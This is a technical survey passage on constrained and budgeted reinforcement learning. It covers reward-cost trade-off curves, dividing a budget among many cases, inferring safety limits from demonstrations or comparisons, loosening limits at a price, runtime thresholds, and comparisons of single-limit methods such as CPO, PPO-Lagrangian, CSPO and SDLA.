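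When a policy's cost is underestimated, a curve of reward against requested budget makes a strict safety limit appear to sacrifice less reward than it does. In the driving test, for example, BFTQ's reward at a budget of 0 would include speed that the car gained in the oncoming lane. Plotting reward against realised cost corrects this.

Budgets that were rare in training distort the curve in the other direction. In the corridor test, reward for the policy trained without varied budgets would drop steeply near a budget of zero, and a manager could conclude that strict safety sacrifices too much reward. Before accepting that, the designer should train a separate policy for the strict budget or write a simple cautious rule by hand. If either earns more reward within the same limit, the curve is too low at that budget.

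Any learned policy may be far from the best one. Apart from noise, each measured point is an achievable trade-off between reward and cost, so the true curve passes through it or above it. The measured slope, however, can be wrong in either direction. If the policy is poor at a budget of 1 and good at 1.5, the measured slope between them is too high, and if the reverse is true, it is too low.

Some of these failures are easy to spot because they leave a dent in the measured curve, while the true curve under a limit on expected cost is concave. Suppose the measured reward is 4.2 at a budget of 1, 4.3 at 1.5 and 5.5 at 2. Choosing between the policies for 1 and 2 with equal probability would earn 4.85 at an average cost of 1.5, so the policy for 1.5 is not the best available. This check doesn't work for limits on the cost of each run, where the true curve can have steps.

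I think the most serious error for safety work is missing rare, severe accidents, because averages can hide them. Suppose one run in 2,000 ends in an accident with a cost of 400. Accidents then add 0.2 to the expected cost, but a test of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case, its average will be 0.2 too low, and the error bars won't show the problem because they are computed from the same runs.

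A designer should plot the worst 1% of runs alongside the average and test situations that could lead to rare accidents. Where exceeding a limit does significant harm, as when an overloaded power grid causes a blackout, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, recommend limits that always hold rather than only on average.

### Choosing a level

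Boutilier says the first aim of his work with Lu was to find the "sweet spot" in spending. They plotted the total value for 1,000 customers at 16 budgets. In their small model, raising the total budget from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 2.7 units of value per unit of budget. From 2,000 to 5,000, the gain is about 1.6 per unit, and it keeps shrinking until the curve is flat.

For an advertiser, the point where the curve goes flat is a natural place to stop raising the budget. The reward in this model already subtracts spending, so beyond that point another dollar of advertising brings in no more than a dollar.

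The same rule would be a mistake for the car. Its reward is speed alone, so the curve flattens only once the car is driving as fast as it can. Choosing the budget at that point would mean accepting any amount of danger for even the smallest gain in speed.

A bend in the curve also doesn't justify a budget by itself. In the example, the corner at 1 keeps 4.2 of the 5.5 available reward at half the maximum cost, but the curve would have the same shape whether a unit of cost stood for an annoyed customer or a broken leg. On a smooth curve, even the apparent position of the bend depends on the scale of the axes.

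The curve shows how much reward is given up for a tighter safety limit. How much harm is acceptable depends on who suffers it, whether they agreed to the risk and what the law allows, and the data include none of this. A manager who keeps a budget of 1.5 instead of 1 accepts 50% more harm in return for 0.8 more reward, and should be willing to defend that exchange to the people at risk.

The designer should record the requested budget, who chose it and why, the policy version, and the measured cost and reward with their error bars. An operator can relax a budgeted policy's limit by typing a new number, so the change is visible only if the system logs it. A new version of the policy also needs a new decision, because someone has to choose whether to use the improvement for more reward or less harm.

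### Dividing one budget among many cases

Often a single limit covers many cases, such as all of an advertiser's customers or all the cars in a fleet. Boutilier and Lu treat dividing the limit among them as a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Each customer has a list of useful budgets, and the planner must pick exactly one from each list without exceeding the total.

As in exact planning, randomising between neighbouring budgets makes the problem easy, and a greedy rule is optimal:

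1. Give every customer a budget of 0.
2. Find the customer whose next segment has the steepest slope, and raise that customer's budget to the end of the segment.
3. Repeat until the remaining money doesn't cover the next segment, and spend what is left on part of it.

Suppose case A has the curve from the start of this section, case B has an invented curve with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.7), and the total budget is 2. The rule first gives A a budget of 1, at a slope of 4.2, and then another 0.5, at a slope of 1.6. B gets the remaining 0.5 because its first segment has a slope of 1.2, which is steeper than A's last slope of 1. The total reward is $5+0.6=5.6$, compared with $4.2+1.2=5.4$ for equal shares.

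The rule in effect sets a single price for all cases, here 1.2. It funds every segment with a higher slope and none with a lower one. (The allocation is optimal only among those that fix each case's expected budget in advance.)

Boutilier and Lu compared the greedy rule with equal shares for 1,000 customers spread evenly over 12 states of their small model:

| Total budget | Greedy rule | Equal shares | Gain |
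|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39,819 | 36,997 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 44,560 | 40,312 | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 53,178 | 47,142 | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 58,357 | 53,774 | 8.5% |

The gain looks larger when measured by the budget saved. Equal shares need a budget of 10,000 to earn 53,774. Since the greedy curve is concave, the greedy rule can earn the same with at most about 5,600. If the budget measured harm, that would be the same benefit with 44% less harm. In the model with 451,582 states, where advertisements have little influence, the gain in value was only 5% to 7%. If all customers start in the same state, the two methods do equally well.

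These figures are exact for the models. With learned curves, the greedy rule also gives more budget to any case whose slope the network has overestimated, so a designer should check the cases that receive the most budget.

#### When the budget is harm to people

Boutilier suggests using budgeted MDPs to divide public resources such as health care. The greedy rule is harder to justify there, because it maximises the total without regard to who gets what. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this can disadvantage some cases to benefit the rest. They replace the total with the generalised Gini function, which ranks the cases from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weights.

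In the example with A and B, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the greedy allocation a score of $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times5=1.92$, lower than the 2.10 for equal shares. Putting all the weight on the worst-off case leads to an even split of reward, about 1.52 each, and reduces the total from 5.6 under the greedy allocation to 3.04. Choosing these weights is as much a moral decision as choosing the total budget.

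Tu and colleagues prove that fairness need not reduce the total reward if all the cases are identical and none is more likely than another to start in a bad state, because some policy that maximises the total then also gives every case the same expected reward. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends this to a platform with many identical participants and to a wider class of fairness measures. But the theorem doesn't apply when the planner already knows that the cases differ.

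Both papers are about sharing rewards fairly, but the people who bear the harm may not be the ones who receive the rewards. If a delivery company divides a total collision risk among districts, the greedy rule gives the most risk to the districts where risky driving saves the most time. The company and its customers get the savings, while the collisions harm whoever is on those streets. A cap on each district's risk would limit this, and the greedy rule can still divide the remaining risk by skipping any district that has reached its cap.

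## Inferring or adjusting the limit automatically

In the examples so far, a person chose the total budget, even when an algorithm divided it among customers or districts. Other methods let an algorithm set or adjust the limit. They infer a limit from people's behaviour or judgements, loosen a stated limit when keeping it would sacrifice too much reward, or recalculate the limit at every step while the system runs.

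### Why cost and limit can't be told apart

A designer may recognise dangerous driving without being able to write a formula for it. An algorithm that learns from such a person has to infer both what counts as cost and how much of it is allowed. But for any positive number $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t k c_t\Big]\le kd .$$

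Exactly the same policies satisfy both conditions, so no record of acceptable behaviour can show which one applies. For example, in a 15-second driving episode without discounting, a cost of $1/15$ per second in the oncoming lane with a limit of 0.1 permits the same driving as a cost of 1 per second with a limit of 1.5.

The limit $d$ can also be included in the cost. Subtracting $(1-\gamma)d$ from the cost of every step lowers the discounted total of an endless run by $d$, so the limit becomes 0. For this reason, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, fix the limit at 0 and learn only the cost, which can then be negative.

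A limit of 0 is convenient for training but awkward for an operator, who can't tighten it by halving it. A limit of −1 would be stricter, but how much stricter depends on the arbitrary scale of the learned cost. To turn a learned constraint into an adjustable budget, someone has to fix the unit, for example by rescaling the cost so that a typical near miss adds 1.

### Learning from demonstrations

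*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates inference from behaviour with an example of two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion is on that bridge, but the simulator leaves it out. An expert who knows about the lion gives up reward by taking the upper bridge, so the algorithm infers a constraint against using the lower one.

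The method trains a classifier whose output is close to 1 for permitted combinations of state and action and close to 0 for forbidden ones. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what the classifier currently forbids.
2. Compare the policy's runs with the expert's.
3. Raise the classifier's output on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's.

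An extra term pushes all outputs towards 1, so the classifier forbids only what it needs to explain the expert's choices.

This procedure learns what to avoid, but not how much of it is tolerable. Anwar and colleagues fix the budget at 0, so any positive cost has the same effect. (In training they use a very small positive budget, because the classifier never outputs exactly 1 and a budget of 0 would rule out every policy.) Under a budget of 0, if an expert overtakes even once, overtaking must always be allowed in that situation. An algorithm needs a soft constraint, one with a positive budget, to learn that overtaking is acceptable a tenth of the time but not half the time. It then can't separate the budget from the scale of the cost.

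Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do without an explicit constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The agent in effect learns from the mixture

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

In a familiar state this is almost the ordinary reward. In a state with $\phi=0.01$, it is almost entirely a penalty of about 4.6. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated one, so that a large reward off the demonstrated path looks less tempting. (The paper's formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is presumably a slip.)

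Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 runs for each of four simulated robot tasks, with people controlling the robot from a keyboard and never incurring any cost. The table gives the results for PointGoal1, where a robot must reach targets among hazards. ICRL is the method of Anwar and colleagues, and VICRL is a later variant that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
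|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 | 0 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| ICRL | 23.2 | 62.6 |
| VICRL | 21.9 | 63.0 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.5 | 49.2 |
| PPO, no constraint (two settings) | 23.6 and 26.7 | 61.0 and 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% compared with unconstrained SAC, the algorithm it builds on, but also reduced reward by 81%. The people who supplied the demonstrations did better on both measures.

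ICRL and VICRL probably had little effect on the robot's safety. They appear to have made it more dangerous than having no constraint at all, but both build on PPO, whose unconstrained cost was around 60, and their results varied by about 10 between training runs. With other settings, ICRL's average cost fell to 42.8, but the robot earned no reward.

The ranking also depends on the task. In PointCircle2, where the robot must stay inside a boundary, VICRL had a cost of 5.5 and SafeQIL had a cost of 29.3, with similar rewards. Unconstrained SAC had a cost of 392. A fixed boundary is probably easier to infer from demonstrations than a safe path through scattered hazards.

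SafeQIL's limit on the value of unfamiliar states may contribute little. Without it, the average cost on PointGoal1 was slightly lower, at 29.0, although it varied much more between the three training runs.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task safely. It is often easier to watch two recorded runs and judge which was safer. Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, learns from such comparisons, along with a label for each run that marks it as safe or unsafe. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of run $\tau$, the model predicts that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

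$$\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

It treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. The predicted probability that a run is safe is therefore $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$.

These formulas fix a scale for the cost, but not a very useful one. A difference of 1 means that people pick the safer run about 73% of the time. The unit therefore measures how consistently people agree on which run is safer, so a run that is only slightly worse than another may get a much higher cost if everyone can see the difference.

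Whether a policy meets a limit on average cost depends on how bad its bad runs are, and comparisons contain little information about that. Suppose the true limit is 20, three runs in four cost 10, and the fourth costs 80. The average is 27.5, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose a model assigns a cost of −1 to each safe run and 2 to the dangerous one. It ranks and labels every run correctly, but its average is −0.25, so the policy appears to comply.

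Li and colleagues correct for this with what they call a dead zone. During training, the learned cost of an unsafe run has to exceed 0 by a margin $\delta$, which pushes that cost higher. If the cost of the dangerous run in the example rises from 2 to 4, the average becomes 0.25 and the model detects the violation.

The PbCRL experiments used simulated robots. In the table, "true constraint" is an ordinary Lagrangian method with access to the real cost and limit, and "no dead zone" is a baseline that uses the standard comparison model.

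| Task | True limit | Cost, true constraint | Cost, PbCRL | Cost, no dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

PbCRL came close to each limit without being given it. On Goal and Button, it also earned almost as much reward as the method that was given the true constraint, but on Push it earned a third less.

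The labels, however, came from a program that applied the true cost and the true limit, so the data already reflected both. Each task used 20,000 queries, and the runs for the first 18,000 came from an agent trained on the true cost. A company that asked people to judge runs would start with much less information. When Li and colleagues made 30% of the preferences wrong on the Goal task, the learned distribution of costs was about five times as far from the true one as with clean labels, and slightly worse than the standard model's.

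The margin $\delta$ also greatly affects the level. On the Goal task, the true cost was 28.1 with no margin, 27.5 with a margin of 0.1, 18.5 with 1 and 16.5 with 2. Choosing the initial margin therefore helps set the limit, in a unit that nobody can interpret. Li and colleagues could see that a margin of 1 worked best because they knew the true costs, which a designer with only preference labels would not know. PbCRL adjusts the margin during policy training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, but that share doesn't measure how bad the unsafe runs are.

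In PbCRL, people also judge one run at a time, but the learned limit applies to the average across runs. Someone who labels a run unsafe may mean that it should never happen, but the limit allows such runs if enough others are safe.

### Loosening a limit at a price

A designer can also state a limit and let the algorithm revise it. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) do this in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* for limits that may be impossible to meet or may reduce reward too much. They adapted the idea from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which concerns other kinds of machine learning.

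Let $\beta_0$ be the stated limit, $u$ the amount of loosening and $h(u)$ a price for loosening that the designer chooses. If $R(\beta)$ is the best reward attainable with budget $\beta$, the algorithm looks for the $u$ that maximises

$$R(\beta_0+u)-h(u).$$

It stops loosening the limit when a little more budget would add no more reward than it adds to the penalty $h$. On a smooth reward–cost curve, this happens where the curve's slope, the extra reward per unit of extra cost, equals the slope of $h$.

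The curve from the previous section has corners at (0, 0), (1, 4.2), (1.5, 5) and (2, 5.5). Suppose the stated limit is 1 and the penalty for loosening it by $u$ is $2u^2$, which has slope $4u$. Just above the limit, the curve has a slope of 1.6, so the limit loosens until $4u=1.6$, which gives $u=0.4$ and a new limit of 1.4. The reward rises by 0.64 and the penalty is 0.32. Doubling the penalty to $4u^2$ gives a limit of 1.2, while halving it to $u^2$ gives 1.5.

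In practice the algorithm doesn't know the curve, so it runs the ordinary Lagrangian method with $\beta_0+u$ as the limit. In each round it also updates the loosening:

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,(\lambda-h'(u)),$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier and $\eta$ the step size. If the limit is impossible to meet, the ordinary method raises $\lambda$ for as long as it runs. Here, a high $\lambda$ loosens the limit until some policy can meet it.

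Ding and colleagues tested this on a small random problem that required a discounted total utility of at least 8, when no policy could achieve more than 5.56. Any solution therefore had to lower the requirement by at least 2.44, however large the penalty for doing so. The algorithm found a feasible level, and it lowered the requirement less when the penalty was higher. When the penalty was low, the basic version kept oscillating, while a version with an extra prediction step settled.

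In a larger test, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid earned reward in one area but also had to spend time in two others. It was required to reach discounted totals of 7 out of a possible 10 in one of these areas and 9 out of a possible 12 in the other. Meeting both requirements was impossible because it would have taken 70% plus 75% of the robot's discounted time. Under a method with fixed limits, the robot never monitored the area with the reward, whereas with adjustable limits it divided its time among all three.

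These experiments used small problems with separate values for each state. Ding and colleagues leave neural networks and learning from samples to future work.

#### The shape of the price

The objective is equivalent to penalizing average cost above a limit, as in the previous section. The main practical difference is that the algorithm outputs the loosened limit as a separate number, which people can inspect.

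Ding and colleagues used squared penalties for loosening the limit in all their experiments. The slope of a squared penalty is 0 at the stated limit, so the first bit of loosening adds almost no penalty, and the limit loosens whenever it reduces reward at all. A designer who wants the stated limit to hold in normal conditions needs a penalty with a positive slope at that limit. With $2u+2u^2$, the limit in the example stays at 1, because the penalty starts at 2 per unit of cost and loosening raises reward by only 1.6 per unit.

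### Adjusting a threshold while running

A budget for a whole run doesn't specify which single action is too dangerous. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the budget into a threshold for each step. If $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ the cost so far and $T$ the number of steps, the threshold is

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}\;g_t ,$$

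apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. The factor $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changes suddenly. If the immediate cost of the policy's next action exceeds $\tau_t$, the system replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk. It can do this with any trained policy.

With a budget of 2 for 20 steps and light traffic ($g_t=1$), the threshold starts at 0.1. If the first ten steps use 0.04 each, 1.6 remains for the other ten and the threshold rises to 0.16. In dense traffic ($g_t=0.5$), it would be 0.08 instead.

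The budget part of Tomashevskiy's threshold can never fall as long as every action passes the check, although Tomashevskiy describes the threshold as tightening when cost accumulates. With $n$ steps left and a remaining budget of $R$, an action may cost at most $R/n$. That leaves at least $R(n-1)/n$ for the other $n-1$ steps, which is again at least $R/n$ per step. Only the traffic factor, or a step that exceeds the threshold, can tighten it. A car that incurs no cost for 19 steps may use the entire budget of 2 on the last one.

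The total cost still can't exceed $B$ on any run, because no action may use more than what is left. This is stronger than a limit on expected cost, but it requires accurate cost predictions and a permitted alternative at every step. In the earlier lorry example, moving closer to the lorry has no immediate cost, so it is allowed. If the lorry then brakes, the car has to swerve and every alternative may exceed the threshold. CAPS, the policy-switching method for robots, avoids some of these situations by also estimating the lowest possible future cost.

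In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the system reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The only baseline was the same policy without checks on its actions. A fixed threshold might have prevented just as many collisions, so the experiment doesn't show that adjusting the threshold helps.

Someone should also reproduce the 92% reduction before a designer relies on it, because some of the detailed results are odd. In 15 of the 16 settings, the car's minimum distance to other vehicles or road boundaries was smaller with the system than without it, even though the system blocks actions for being too close. The tables also list nearly identical standard deviations for collision rates, risk scores and distances, which are on different scales.

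### Whether reward ends up setting the limit

One objection to setting the limit automatically is that an optimiser with control over its own limit will loosen it whenever doing so would increase reward. The usual reply is that the designer still controls the penalty for loosening the limit, the data, or an outer cap on cost.

The objection describes what Ding and colleagues' method is meant to do. The penalty for loosening the limit restrains this behaviour, but only relative to the size of the rewards. Suppose the designer in the worked example multiplies all rewards by ten, perhaps because the company starts counting revenue in a different currency. The slopes of the curve become 42, 16 and 10. With the stated limit and the penalty of $2u^2$ unchanged, the limit now loosens from 1 to 2, which is the cost of a policy with no limit. Choosing a penalty also requires the designer to weigh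 harm against reward, which is the judgement that a limit was supposed to avoid.

Capping the limit is a better safeguard. The algorithm already keeps the loosening $u$ within a set range after each update, so a designer can cap the limit at 1.2 by setting the top of that range to $u=0.2$. If no policy can meet a limit of 1.2, the system should stop and ask a person to decide.

When the limit comes from people's judgements, the policy can't change it directly, but training can still produce behaviour whose cost the model underestimates. On the Goal task, the policy from Li and colleagues' baseline had an average learned cost of 0.12, just above the learned limit of 0, but its true cost was 35% over the true limit. New labels for the policy's own runs help correct such errors. On the same task, PbCRL had a true cost of 22.7 when it learned only from old runs, and 18.5 when it also received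 new labels during training. A designer who fixes the data once and then keeps optimising therefore has less control than the reply suggests.

Demonstrations reveal a constraint when the expert gives up reward to satisfy it, so the inference depends on the reward. If an expert avoids a bridge with a lion on it, but the other bridge is also quicker, the choice is no evidence of danger. An agent that learns from this expert but has a different reward might then cross the bridge with the lion. The inferred limit also depends on the demonstrators' incentives. Couriers paid per delivery may take more risks than the public would accept, and a limit inferred from their driving would permit the same risks. The designer should record whose behaviour or judgements produced the limit, just as they would record who chose a numerical budget.

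Tomashevskiy's method has a built-in outer cap, because a person sets $B$ and the policy can't change it. The policy in the experiments was trained without the checks. A policy trained with them could learn to save its budget for one dangerous but profitable action near the end of a run. A fixed ceiling on $\tau_t$ would prevent this.

A designer can test any learned limit by multiplying all rewards by ten, retraining, and measuring the harm directly instead of with the learned cost. If the harm clearly increases, the limit depends partly on the size of the rewards.

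## Choosing between a fixed limit and a budgeted policy

Someone who already knows the limit and expects it to stay the same may not need a budgeted policy. For example, the law may cap a plant's emissions, or a motor may burn out above a certain temperature. A manager can't trade either limit against reward, so a curve showing the reward at other limits is of little use.

### The case for one fixed limit

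Training for one fixed limit, such as 0.05, devotes every episode to that limit. BFTQ instead draws starting budgets evenly between 0 and 1, so only one episode in twenty starts with a budget of 0.05 or less. This matters because budgeted policies have often failed at strict limits. BFTQ exceeded a budget of 0, and CAPS exceeded the strictest limit on 20 of 38 tasks.

A single limit is also easier to test. By the earlier calculation, about 300 clean runs can support a claim about one limit, while the same claim for ten budgets at once takes about 5,300.

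Finally, a network trained for one fixed limit has no budget input, so nobody can loosen the limit in operation. A company could lock a budgeted policy's input at 0.05, but the network would still contain the behaviour for 0.5, and one misplaced decimal point would activate it.

### What single-limit methods achieve

Two older methods are still standard baselines. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017) searches for the best policy close to the current one, using a linear estimate of how the cost will change. PPO-Lagrangian (2019) adds a Lagrange multiplier to the ordinary PPO algorithm and takes less computation per update than CPO. According to the *Case Study* from the makers of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, both methods optimize for high rewards during training, but their violations fluctuate a lot, especially with PPO-Lagrangian. Its multiplier rises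 only after the cost exceeds the limit, so the correction comes late.

The method in *CSPO* adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is too high. If the cost exceeds the limit by $g>0$, the effective multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla g$ measures how fast the cost changes with the network's parameters, and $\alpha$ is the share of the violation that the correction tries to remove. With $g=5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the correction moves the parameters by 1.25 if the gradient has length 2, and by 0.25 if it has length 10. Either step would remove half the violation if the cost changed in a straight line. An equal step in both cases would be too timid in the first or overshoot in the second.

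The paper compares CSPO with 11 other single-limit methods on nine simulated robot tasks, all with a limit of 25. The table gives reward and cost for seven of them.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |
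| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |

CSPO's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, but it didn't always earn the most reward. On HalfCheetah, a method called FOCOPS also met the limit and earned 2,871, compared with CSPO's 2,008. The designers set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks.

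In theory, the correction doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem, because it disappears once the policy meets the limit. But the paper proves that an update reduces the violation only when the violation is above a certain size, so small violations can persist during training.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Their method, SDLA, recalculates the multiplier from each batch of runs. In the simple case where every run has the same cost $C$ and the limit is $d$, the multiplier works out as

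$$\lambda=\beta\,(2C-d),$$

or 0 if that is negative. (Here $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly the multiplier responds, not a budget. The multiplier also has a maximum.) With a limit of 25 and their setting of 0.1, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit. When costs vary, the formula gives extra weight to runs with high reward after the penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested SDLA on HASARD, a benchmark of six first-person tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. SDLA's average cost was within the budget in all 18 settings, compared with three for PPO-Lagrangian. Most of PPO-Lagrangian's overruns were below 15%, but one was 95%. SDLA earned the most reward of the methods that met the budget in every setting, and it earned more than human players in six.

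SDLA still exceeded the cost limit during training, in 6.7% of updates on the Ant task and 27.1% on Swimmer. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in 38.7% of updates on Ant.

The theory behind SDLA covers small problems with a separate entry for each state, and its bound on violations can be loose. If a known safe policy has a cost 5 below the limit and a reward 10 below the highest possible, the bound under the experimental settings allows the final policy to exceed its limit by about 7.8. Raising $\beta$ tightens this bound but loosens the one on lost reward.

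### Staying within the limit during training

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee that covers training too. Their program learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and plans against many possible versions of that world:

1. Before training, it draws a large number of random models that fit what the designer already knows.
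2. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is below the limit, minus a safety margin, in every one of these models. The policy must also visit enough situations where the program is still uncertain.
3. It runs the policy for one episode, adjusts the models to fit the new data and repeats step 2. It stops when no safe policy would teach it enough.

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy's expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, though the cost of a single run may exceed it. At $\delta=0.025$, the probability that this holds throughout training is at least 95%.

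The proven guarantee holds only if the designer knows a bound on how far the real world differs from their initial model and has a starting policy that is safe in every world within that bound.

The safety margin has to be

$$\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\zeta$ is how closely at least one model must match the real world, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a match to within 0.000025 everywhere. Drawing such a model by chance would take an enormous number of attempts. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

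In two simulated balancing tasks, the program met its limit throughout training, while a version that planned with only the average model did not. Starting from recorded drives, the researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The car stayed safe during three training runs, but it used neural networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

This kind of guarantee is hard to combine with a wide range of budgets. A program can't learn from its own experience how to use a budget of 0.5 unless it sometimes behaves that dangerously. A company that has to train its program around people should therefore train for one strict limit, or for a range of budgets below it. Learning to use larger budgets requires a simulator or existing records.

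### When nobody knows the right number

A fixed limit depends on someone choosing a suitable number, and a number that suits one task can be a poor choice for another. Li and colleagues normally gave each of their six robot tasks its own limit, but in a separate test they used a limit of 20 for all of them. The table shows the rewards for PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, and for PbCRL, which learned them from comparisons.

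| Task | Usual limit | PPO-Lagrangian: usual limit → 20 | PbCRL: usual limit → 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 → 2,803 | 2,367 → 2,565 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 → 3,075 | 2,659 → 2,790 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 → 6,248 | 5,247 → 5,761 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 (same limit) | 23.41 (same limit) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 → 1.81 | 3.20 → 1.77 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 → 2.62 | 8.73 → 1.78 |

Li and colleagues describe the returns of all four methods they tested as near zero on Push and Button, where the best returns were 1.90 and 2.62. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell by 62% on Push and 71% on Button. On the three running tasks, allowing four times the cost raised its reward by at most 7%.

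A budgeted policy would have revealed these differences without a second round of training. But the test doesn't show that any one task needs an adjustable limit. A designer who builds only the Push robot can choose 35 and train once. A low reward also doesn't prove that 20 is too strict, because PPO-Lagrangian met that limit on both tasks. If the cost stood for injuries, 20 might be the right limit and the robot might not be worth using.

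### Comparisons at the same limit

The fairest test would be to train a budgeted policy and a good single-limit policy for the same length of time and compare them at the same strict limit. None of the comparisons below quite does that.

Yu and colleagues come close with PPOSaute, a method that adds the remaining budget to the state and is designed to keep every run within the limit. The table gives reward and cost for five running and swimming robots, with a limit of 25.

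| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SDLA | PPOSaute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,206 / 22.5 | 3,200 / 19.7 | 2,979 / 16.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 / 18.7 | 3,027 / 19.8 | 2,901 / 16.2 |
| Hopper | 962 / 14.0 | 1,682 / 14.7 | 1,651 / 17.9 |
| Swimmer | 65 / 28.0 | 116 / 20.4 | 36 / 3.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,982 / 13.5 | 3,147 / 14.2 | 2,411 / 18.9 |

SDLA earned more reward than PPOSaute on every task, though only 2% more on Hopper. Some of the difference may come from PPOSaute's stricter safety goal. PPOSaute's costs varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4, compared with 2.9 to 19.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the visual tasks in HASARD, however, PPOSaute met the budget in only 7 of 18 settings. These results concern the effect of putting the budget in the state, since PPOSaute was also trained for a single limit.

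Yao and colleagues did train one policy, CCPO, for many limits. Besides the earlier comparison with three combined single-limit TRPO policies, they tested a set of six. These are the averages over four tasks and all the limits tested:

| Method | Reward | Average excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CCPO, data from three limits | 552 | 0.69 |
| Three separate policies | 501 | 16.72 |
| Six separate policies | 506 | 12.49 |

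Doubling the number of separate policies didn't help much, and on Car-Circle it raised the average excess from 7.8 to 11.9. But the separate policies hadn't been trained for most of the limits in this test, and CCPO's advantage is in handling such limits. A company that needs exactly three limits would want the results at those three.

We can't calculate them from the reported averages, because those averages are inconsistent with the 13 limits that the paper lists. On Drone-Circle, CCPO's average excess was 0.47 at the ten new limits. Even if the excess at the other three were zero, the average over all 13 would be 0.36, but the paper reports 0.32.

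*Beyond Hard Constraints* criticises earlier Lagrangian methods that learn from recorded data as unstable and hard to tune. Its comparison on 38 tasks includes only methods meant for changing budgets, so it doesn't measure what a designer would gain or lose by training for one limit.

A reader also can't fill the gap by comparing tables from different papers. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian earned 1,841 in *CSPO* and 2,940 in Yu and colleagues' paper. That difference is larger than most of the differences between algorithms.

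The evidence on training effort is just as patchy. SDLA adds about 1.5% to PPO-Lagrangian's computing time, but it needs another training run for each new limit. CCPO takes more computation than Lagrangian methods because it solves an optimisation problem for each limit during training. BFTQ needed more training passes than ten separate policies did on one task, but far fewer on another. As a rough guide, if a budgeted policy takes five times as long to train as a single-limit policy, it starts to save time at the sixth limit.

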